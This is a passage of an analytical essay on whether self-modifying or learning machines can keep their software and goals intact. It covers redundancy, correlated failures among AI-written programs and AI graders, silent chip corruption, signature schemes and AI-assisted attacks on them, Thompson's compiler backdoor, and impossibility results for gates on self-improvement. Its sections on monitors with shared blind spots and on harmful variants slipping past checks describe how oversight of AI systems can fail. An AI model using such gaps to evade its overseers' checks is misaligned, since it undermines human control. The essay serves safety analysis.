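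A reader asked how much storage this would take for a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) over a billion years. Finnveden answered with a deliberately crude scheme in which the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. He used an error rate for ordinary working memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day.

| Copies of each bit | Outcome after a billion years |
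|---|---|
| 1 | A given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | One or two million bits are wrong |
| 5 | The whole petabyte is intact with probability 99.99% |

For larger accidents, he assumed that the institution keeps five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and can replace a lost site within a day. That gives about a 99.96% chance that at least one site is always standing. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data. An institution could easily afford that for a few critical files, but probably not for everything it stores.

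The arithmetic is right, but the second figure depends heavily on the five sites failing independently. It implies that all five are lost on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years, roughly 200 times the age of the universe. Any single cause that could destroy all five, such as a war or a faulty deletion command, would dominate the risk unless it were even rarer, and nobody could show that a faulty deletion command is that rare. The calculation does show that independent accidents are a negligible part of the risk, so almost all of it comes from shared causes.

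*AGI and Lock-in* accepts this, but says that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy everything. It cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation or the species, and argues that machines would be much safer because they could do without sunlight for years. If they were a hundred times safer, the risk would be about 1% over a million years, but destruction would be nearly certain over a billion. Survival for millions of years then looks feasible, but the longer figures need much stronger protection against global disasters than copying provides.

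Forethought also argues that codes would make a self-spreading program much less likely to arise by accident. Biological diseases evolve because organisms make errors in copying their genes, and codes could reduce such errors in software to almost nothing. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems with different experiences would still differ, and that codes offer no protection against changes that arise from correct processing. Ellen's argument relies on that second source of variation.

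Formation Research, a group concerned about undesirable futures becoming permanent, accepts the storage argument and says that nobody has worked on it explicitly since. Its worry, nearly the opposite of Ellen's, is that a digital dictator could hold its goals without error forever. People might then want a way to make those goals drift, and one of the group's proposals is to inject random noise into the system while it runs.

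### When copies fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several supposedly independent copies or checkers fail together. If three copies take a majority vote and each fails independently with probability 0.001, the vote fails about 3 times in a million. If a shared cause, such as a power surge, also disables all three with probability 0.0001, the vote fails about 1 time in 10,000. That is more than 30 times as often, although the surge causes less than a tenth of any one copy's failures. Adding two more copies makes almost no difference, because the surge disables them as well.

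Hardware designers look for causes that could make redundant parts fail together, but they sometimes miss one. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Identical copies of a program don't protect against a design fault, since they all contain it. The usual proposal is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. At the time of the experiment, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control wing surfaces on the A310. Some engineers argued that the individual programs could be less reliable, and so cheaper, because voting would make up for it.

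Programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, as in the example above. But two programs fail together on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, whereas the rate would be 1 in a million if their failures were independent. In general, if *θ* is the chance that a separately written program fails on a given input, the chance that two programs fail together is the average of *θ*² over all inputs. That exceeds the square of the average *θ*, which is the rate for independent failures, by the variance of *θ*, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

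Knight and Leveson measured how far the failures of separately written programs depart from statistical independence. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

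The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap. Some of the shared faults came from subtle mathematics. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision.

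Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, but not that it is useless. Both points held up in a repetition of the experiment with AI.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. In the most common mistake, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. The circle through all three points is too large when they form a triangle with an obtuse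 angle. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program. Voting did not correct the shared mistake, and the worst group of three failed on 419 inputs.

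### Models that make the same mistakes

Self-modifying machines would probably rely on other machines, perhaps AI models, to check the changes. Several recent studies measure how independent different models are of one another.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three programs voting and 0.91 with five, only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, even when they told the model to be unconventional. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum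 permitted size, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When models graded one another, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake.

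It isn't clear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models matched more often, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed less like other models' programs, though programs written by the same strong model still failed in similar ways. The two studies measured different things, and both used models well behind the best of late 2026.

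*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations can be converted into an equivalent number of independent checkers. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same size, with correlation *ρ* between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

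For monitoring, the checkers' shared blind spots matter more than their average miss rate. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of harmful variants. If they miss them independently, one in a million gets past all three. If half of the variants each checker misses are invisible to all three, about 1 in 200 gets past, and a fourth checker with the same blind spot won't change that. The hidden class of variants in the earlier model could arise this way in practice. More varied checkers would shrink that class, but the number of checkers is a poor guide to its size.

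### Chips that miscalculate without warning

Redundancy ought to work better for hardware, because physical defects in separate chips are less likely to coincide. The main difficulty is a fault called *silent data corruption*, in which a chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports an error. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch this. If a faulty chip adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores the 5 and protects it against later corruption.

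Corruption in storage is very rare by comparison. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts a 2007 study at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which wrote about 97 petabytes to its computers over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. That rate, about one byte in a billion, is still far higher than independent flips would leave in Finnveden's scheme, because the scheme assumes that every copy is checked daily.

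Defective processors are more common than their makers intend. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, while bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays used to affect about one device in a million. Chip makers usually target 100 defective parts per million for commercial products, according to Computer Architecture Today, a research community's blog. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba reported 361 per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*. These rates count defective devices, which may miscalculate only rarely.

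AI training uses thousands of chips at once on one model, so even rare faults turn up regularly. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure equals about one detected event per 400 years of operation for a single chip. The true rate is presumably higher, because the count excludes undetected corruption.

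The newest study of real defective chips, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It examined 23 defective graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, from a large production cluster. Standard tests missed over 60% of defective devices. Many faults appeared only with particular data, so a chip could pass a general stress test and then fail on a specific batch of training examples. Some chips developed faults as they aged. The team dealt with 40 incidents by rerunning the exact failed computation on the same data.

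These faults differ from those in simple error models in two ways. First, they can change more bits than a single-error code can repair. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, found that most bit-flip corruptions changed more than one bit. Second, von Neumann assumed that each gate fails at random, independently each time, but a defective chip may give the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same data, so rerunning the calculation on that chip may not reveal the error.

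Repeating a calculation on a different chip usually exposes a defective chip's mistake. One method Meta describes repeats randomly chosen training steps on separate "shadow" machines and halts the run if the results disagree. If one device in a thousand is defective, the chance that two of three given chips are defective is about 3 in a million, as in the voting example, and both would also have to go wrong on the same calculation. Repeating every step would double the computing bill, so companies check only a sample. Comparing chips of the same type would not reveal a design flaw, because they would all share it. In 1994, for example, a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor made all the affected chips give the same wrong answers to certain divisions.

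Detection can also be slow. Meta (2022) reported that tests running alongside normal work could find 70% of corruptions within 15 days. The other 30% showed up only in more thorough tests on machines taken out of service, which could take about six months to reach the same coverage. During training, some corruption is obvious because it produces values that aren't numbers, and these spread until the run stops. Other corruption produces wrong values within the normal range, which the chips exchange as if they were right, and the effect on the model may take weeks or months to notice.

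When a chip corrupts a model's parameters without reporting an error, engineers restore the model from a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved earlier in the run. But the checkpoints saved since the fault began also contain corrupted values, which the storage system's error-correcting codes have preserved exactly. The engineers have to work out when the chip started making errors so they can find a checkpoint from before then.

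## What cryptographic integrity checks certify

Error-correcting codes protect a file against accidental changes, but not against a program that rewrites the file and computes new check bits to match. An *integrity check* is a cryptographic test that data are identical to data approved earlier, and it detects both deliberate and accidental changes.

### One update, from approval to execution

Suppose the warehouse's engineers approve a new gripping routine and have to get it to every robot unaltered. They start by computing the hash of the routine's file. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the string. A robot that has the correct hash can compute the hash of the file it received and compare the two.

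If the hash function's output behaves like a random string, a randomly altered file passes with probability 2^−256, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A system that tested a trillion altered files every second for a billion years would have less than 1 chance in 10⁴⁸ of accepting one. Forging a second file with the same hash as the approved one would take about 2^256 attempts, as far as anyone knows. Someone who writes both files and submits the harmless one for approval needs only about 2^128 attempts, because any matching pair will do, but that is still infeasible.

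The robot also has to check that the hash is genuine, since an intruder who can replace the file could replace the hash too. A *digital signature* makes this check possible. The engineers keep a private key, and every robot stores the matching public key. In the RSA scheme, the public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes. As a small example, suppose the product is 33, the public exponent is 3 and the private exponent is 7. To sign a hash of 4, the engineers compute 4⁷ and keep the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. The robot computes 16³, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent, so real keys use products of about 600 digits.

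If the private key stays secret and a certain mathematical problem is hard, an attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a file the engineers haven't signed. Nobody has proved that any of the problems used in current signature schemes is hard.

A *hash tree* lets the robot check one block of a large file without hashing the rest. The engineers split the file into blocks, hash each block, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains, and sign that one. In a file of about a million blocks, the robot needs just 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, to check a block. It can therefore check blocks whenever it reads them, instead of checking the whole file once at installation.

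When the robot restarts, it goes through *verified start-up*. The first program to run is stored in read-only memory, whose contents the manufacturer fixed when making the chip. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the gripping routine. If a check fails, the robot stops or loads an earlier approved copy. Old versions also have valid signatures, so the chip keeps a version counter that can only go up, to prevent an intruder from reinstalling a version with a known fault.

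Selection can do little to defeat such a check, because there are no partial successes to accumulate. Arthur's combination lock opens in ten minutes because each wheel stays in place once it is correct. But a hash that matches in 255 of its 256 bits fails exactly as a completely wrong one does. A harmful variant is far more likely to spread by being approved or by arising somewhere the check doesn't cover.

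### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the file may have been harmful already. In 2020, intruders who had broken into the software company SolarWinds added a back door to one of its products before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which had a valid signature. If the engineers themselves approve the routine that skips the safety check, verified start-up will protect that routine too, because it doesn't test whether a change deserved a signature.

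The check also covers only what the designers chose to measure. In 2024 a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft had certified the program that read the file, but not the data files, which CrowdStrike sent out separately.

Learning makes this gap much wider. The warehouse robots retrain every night, so each morning their parameters have a hash that nobody has approved. The operator could freeze the parameters between approvals, but the robots would then stop learning overnight. Signing only the training program would allow the learning but leave its results unchecked. A useful compromise is to record each night's hash without approving it, so that engineers can later establish which parameters a robot was running and restore an earlier set exactly. Even when every part is frozen, two robots with approved software can begin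 to react to each other's movements, and hash checks can't detect this new connection, which is also a variant, because it leaves every hash unchanged.

A program can also change in memory after it passes the check at start-up. In 2014 researchers showed that software could flip bits in memory it had no permission to touch, by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Frequent rechecking shortens the time such a change can go undetected. A processor that hashes a gigabyte per second could recheck a ten-gigabyte model every minute using a sixth of its time. But the intermediate results of a running calculation have no approved original to compare against, so hashing can't detect that a defective chip has computed them wrongly.

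### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, raised the problem of who checks the tools that build software. Programmers write source code, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into instructions for the machine. The compiler is itself a translated program, usually translated by an earlier version of the same compiler.

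Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a back door. When it compiles a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code, leaving nothing for a reader to find. Anyone who uses the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from that clean source will get another altered compiler. Checking hashes doesn't expose the attack, because the source matches the approved source and the compiler matches the one everybody has been using.

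Thompson's compiler is a good illustration of what Ellen fears, because it is a harmful variant that normal maintenance reproduces. However, Thompson had to design it. The alteration must both recognise a compiler's source and reinsert itself correctly, and a version that did only one of these would be lost at the next rebuild. The example therefore gives little reason to expect undirected changes to produce such a variant.

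In work published in 2005 and extended in 2009, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed how to detect such an alteration using a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result should behave as the suspect compiler is supposed to, although its instructions will differ because a different compiler produced them.
2. Use that result to translate the same source again.
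3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

Two compilers that behave identically must produce identical output from the same source. So if the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its own source, made by the compiler itself, the files in step 3 will match. The translation must also involve no randomness, so details such as time stamps have to be removed. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, and the files matched. The test also exposed a Lisp compiler that had been deliberately altered.

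The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching hidden alteration. This condition is easier to meet than the independence that voting requires, because most accidental mistakes in the second compiler would cause a mismatch and prompt someone to investigate. The test would miss the alteration if the same person had tampered with both compilers, so it matters who wrote them. A match also shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, and someone still has to judge whether that source is sound.

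### Does the regress of checkers end?

Ellen argues that a machine which checks its own code would need an error checker that stays nearly perfect for millennia, then a checker for that checker, and so on. Monitoring the effects of one piece of code takes several other pieces, each with effects of its own. And as the machine learns, it has to upgrade the checker, which creates more variants to check.

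Whether this regress is vicious depends on how large a checker has to be compared with what it checks. Suppose every checker is a fraction *c* of the size of the thing it checks. The whole tower of checkers then adds up to

*c* + *c*² + *c*³ + …

If *c* is 1%, even an infinite tower of checkers adds about 1.01% to the size of the system. If each checker must be twice as large as what it checks, the levels grow as 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no machine could hold them all.

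For integrity checks, *c* is tiny. A program of a few thousand bytes can hash a file of any size, though larger files take longer. The checker doesn't need upgrading when the robots learn something new, because a hash function processes new routines the same way as old ones. Ellen's description fits a checker that tries to work out everything a piece of code will do. If that takes more code than the original, a complete tower is impossible, though a controller may not need to know every effect to keep people safe.

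In practice, engineers end the chain of checks at a small part that they trust for reasons outside the machine. In 2023 the GNU Guix project built a collection of software from source, starting from a 357-byte program, short enough to inspect by hand. The process still relied on an existing operating system kernel and some build tools. Another approach is to prove the trusted part correct. In 2009 researchers completed a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, an operating system kernel, meet their specification. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

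A trusted program can stay the same for centuries, but the chip that holds it wears out, and in Ellen's scenario machines make the replacement without human help. The factory can read back the stored program and compare it with the original, but a hash can't verify the circuits that run it. Finding faults in those circuits takes physical tests or comparison with other chips. The regress of checks therefore ends for software, but the chip still needs a different kind of check.

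### Replacing cryptography before it fails

The trusted part can't stay fixed indefinitely either, because it contains a signature scheme that somebody may learn to break. The hash function MD5 appeared in 1992, and by 2004 researchers could produce two files with the same MD5 hash. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used this weakness to forge a Microsoft signature and pass itself off as a Windows update.

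AI has sped up this kind of research. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the engineer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software, then factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days. *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an attack from the same month that forges signatures from 1024-bit RSA keys without factoring them.

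In November two Google DeepMind agents repeated that forgery in under four days, compared with five months for the first team. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*, reports that it took the equivalent of 391 years of work on a single processor core, down from 1,380. Factoring the key directly would take at least 500,000. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation. A separate DeepMind proposal would cut the computation needed to factor each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30 after a shared preparation stage, but nobody has implemented it.

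The forgery works only if the signing service first answers about 4 billion requests containing data the attacker chose. A service that signed ten updates a day would take more than a million years to answer that many. The attack also doesn't work as described if the service hashes each file itself. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Old equipment is still a concern because NIST, the US standards agency, has long barred new 1024-bit signatures but allows machines to verify old ones. An RSA signature doesn't show when it was made, so a robot that accepts the old signatures could accept a new forgery.

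Newer schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated work to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Researchers had been able to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had survived two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, although they had known about the attack since June, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum.

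HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. So is ML-DSA, a signature standard approved by NIST that some systems now use to sign software (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). In late November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. The result describes how the running time of an attack grows with *n*, the size of each structured component. If the running time is exponential in *n*, doubling *n* doubles the exponent. With the new algorithm, the exponent grows roughly as the square of log *n*, so increasing *n* from 256 to 512 raises it by only about a quarter.

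The standards are safe from this attack for now. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in them and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

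The more immediate problem is with older cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the findings don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm, so outsiders can't yet tell which signatures to worry about. Both plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), US agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency called the threat significant in its own notice that day.

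*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that AI agents are ending "security by scarcity of human attention", meaning that some schemes looked strong partly because few experts had time to attack them. If so, a scheme's past survival is weaker evidence of its security than it used to be. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is helpful because the world is already choosing new schemes, and those that withstand AI attacks will deserve more confidence.

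These advances help deliberate forgers but barely raise the chance that an accidental change, the kind Ellen's argument is about, will go undetected. A randomly altered file still passes even MD5 with a probability of only 2^−128. Weak cryptography matters more if some part of the machine is capable of doing this research and has a reason to forge an approval.

A long-lived machine can prepare for a signature scheme being broken by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. CIRG recommends such hybrids, and also recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. An AI that gets better at mathematics in general might still break both signatures. One of them could be a hash-based signature, which depends only on the strength of a hash function but takes up several thousand bytes, compared with 256 for a 2048-bit RSA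 signature.

The replacement also has to arrive before the old scheme fails. Until then, the engineers can sign the new key with the old one, and the robots will accept it. Once someone can forge the old key's signatures, a robot can't tell the engineers' new key from an intruder's. If the only trusted key is in read-only memory, the engineers have to replace the chip.

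## Judging a change that no stored copy can settle

Suppose that over a few weeks of nightly training, the warehouse robots learn to cut through an aisle that people use. They obey every rule their engineers wrote, slowing to walking pace and keeping a metre away from anyone they detect. Deliveries speed up, and the camera that counts near-collisions records fewer because people have started to avoid the aisle. Has something gone wrong?

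If a stray particle had flipped a bit in the robots' software, the engineers could confirm the error by comparing the file with the stored original. But the robots' parameters change every night, whether they learn something useful or harmful, so a mismatch with last month's copy shows only that they have learned. Whether the shortcut is a mistake depends on whether people were meant to be able to use the aisle, which nobody wrote down. If it is a mistake, it is a functional error, and comparing the parameters with an earlier version can't show that.

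### What counts as an error at each layer

Ellen argues that this problem gets worse as engineers build more layers on top of the hardware. Each layer has its own faults and needs its own countermeasures.

| Layer | Typical fault | Countermeasure | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | Interference flips a bit | Redundant copies | What someone stored |
| Network packets | A wire distorts the data | A checksum exposes the fault and the sender tries again | What the sender sent |
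| Applications | A malicious program arrives from another machine | Signatures of known malware | A list of programs already known to be bad |
| Neural networks | Training produces a harmful response to some inputs | Partial methods | Somebody's judgement of what the network should do |

Ellen is right that engineers who succeed at one layer learn little about how to find errors at the next, and that "error" becomes more ambiguous at higher layers. The malware row shows this. A bit can be checked against an original, but a virus scanner has only a list of known viruses, so it can miss a new one. The lower layers still matter, because testing a network is pointless if the network that runs isn't the one the engineers tested. And many errors at the top are unambiguous, such as a robot driving into someone, which people can object to without a theory of value.

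Ellen's opponents concede the main point, that error-correcting codes don't cover every change that could come from learning. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, told Ellen this, though he said the codes can keep the same programs available for aeons. He also thought there were other reasons why a learning system might keep its properties, good or terrible. Forethought explains that learning could shift an AI's goals because those goals may not be separate from the habits of thought it updates as it learns, and because they depend on concepts whose meaning may change. A robot with a rule about "staff", for example, has to decide whether a contractor counts.

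Shulman also mentioned a better use for the stored original, which is to evaluate later versions. Forethought suggests three signs that a newer version has drifted:

- Its wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- The original, given a short and faithful summary of the newer version's reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
- Its conclusions depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

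The warehouse could restart last year's model, give it a summary noting that people now avoid the aisle, and see whether it rejects the shortcut. This would work only if somebody had noticed the empty aisle and included it in the summary. Last year's model might also reject useful changes because it lacked the information to evaluate them, or approve the shortcut because it never took into account who used the aisle. Still, it helps to judge a changing system with a model that stays the same, and storage codes can preserve that model.

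### Why no program can judge every program

No program can judge every possible change by working out what the new version will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either every program has it or none does.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever run a robot's motor above its limit. If one could, we could take any program A that doesn't touch the motor and write a new program that runs A first and then overspeeds the motor. The new program is dangerous exactly when A finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For example, A might search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes,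 and stop if it finds one. To decide whether the new program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a famous question in number theory.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, found the same limit for viruses, which he defined as programs that modify other programs to include a copy of themselves, possibly altered. If a detector could always recognise a virus from its code, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects other programs if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, so the detector would be wrong either way. Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem, because copying can be legitimate. Under Cohen's definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus.

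These proofs leave a great deal open. Cohen pointed out that some detector can catch any particular virus, even though no detector can catch them all. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The program that defeats the detector has to contain that detector and do the opposite of what it predicts, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Cohen dismissed the idea that a virus might arise spontaneously, comparing it to monkeys typing one at random.

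Cohen also saw that if a system keeps running during a clean-up, the virus can reinfect programs that are already clean. The clean-up program therefore generally has to spread faster than the virus, unless part of the system is cut off during cleaning. The same condition holds in the copying model, where harmful variants die out only if removal outpaces copying.

Checking every state a real computer can reach is impractical, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. It is possible in principle only because the computer's memory is finite.

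### Tests with a time limit

A self-modifying system also has to decide whether a new version is better than the current one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call the procedure that decides this a gate. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it never rejects one. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches an answer can be both sound and complete for all programs. As in Cohen's proof, the counterexample is a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

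Randomness doesn't get around the result either. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the chance of acceptance, and get the right answer every time. The theorem rules out such a program. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate it misjudges harder to construct, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human.

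Either property is easy to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Engineers can also get both by asking a smaller question. If the gate considers a finite list of candidates and measures only what each does within a fixed number of steps, it can simply run them all. The self-referring candidate now fails, because it can't finish running the gate before its time is up. (Exhaustive checks can still take far too long, although some arguments that they *must* take exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose refutation Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* in October 2026.)

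The time limit creates a different problem. Moser and colleagues construct a program that can solve all of its tasks, but too slowly for the test to count any. With ten tasks, each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that measured this score perfectly would accept every update.

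This example is much closer to Ellen's worry than the self-referring programs are, because it needs no adversary. It shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the lost abilities, so the damage depends on how often the engineers run one. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the decline could become if the proposed changes adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

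### Changes that arrive with a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a checker that accepts only programs it can confirm are safe, so it rejects some safe ones. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this into a practical method that they called *proof-carrying code*.

The computer that will run a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. A small checker works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then verifies each step. A valid proof shows that the program obeys the policy, no matter who wrote the program or how they found the proof, whereas a signature shows only that someone approved the file. If someone tampers with the program afterwards, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that it obeys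 the policy.

Suppose a gripping routine starts with the motor power at 0 and adds 5 units at a time until the parcel stops slipping, but only while the power is below 80. The policy is that the power must never exceed 100. Nobody can predict how many times the loop will run, because that depends on the parcel. The proof needs only one claim, that the power is always below 85. This is true at the start. If the power is below 80, adding 5 leaves it below 85, and from 80 upwards the routine adds nothing. So the claim stays true however long the loop runs. A claim like this can be checked mechanically, though finding it can take ingenuity.

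*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the method to a system that can change its own interpreter, the part that determines what its programs mean. A person, a language model or a search program may propose a change, but a small proof checker admits it only with a valid proof that existing programs keep their meaning. In one trial, the checker admitted a change that made a number placed in front of other numbers multiply them, so that "2 3 4" gave 24, while 1 + 2 still gave 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, for which no valid proof exists. The admission rules can also change, but only through another check one level up.

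Amin's policy suits additions better than learning. When the warehouse robots find a better grip, the new grip replaces the old one, and a rule that preserves all existing behaviour would forbid that. The robots would need a policy that protects only the properties that matter, such as the power limit.

The most ambitious design of this kind is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, including the code that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial program, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever its makers know about its environment. It then tries out proof-generating programs until one proves that making a certain rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. Leaving it alone includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also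 shows that waiting isn't worthwhile.

Such a machine has to pass up improvements that it can't prove. Some have no proof, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and others have proofs that are too long to find. Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements, but a system can still keep improving if its check recognises only half of the good changes, as Scrivens's calculation showed. A more serious problem is that the Gödel machine must prove a claim about its expected success over the rest of its lifetime, which is much harder than proving that a motor stays below 85 units of power.

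### Trusting a successor

One critic of Ellen's argument proposed that an aligned AI could design its own successor before doing anything else. The successor would be robust enough to stay aligned, with enough error correction to keep its copies intact until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that the critic was giving error-correcting codes a magical power across all the layers of the system. That is a fair criticism of relying on codes, but the plan mainly needs a way for the first AI to establish that the successor's decisions will be safe. The first AI can't do this by predicting every decision, because if it could, the successor would be no cleverer than it is.

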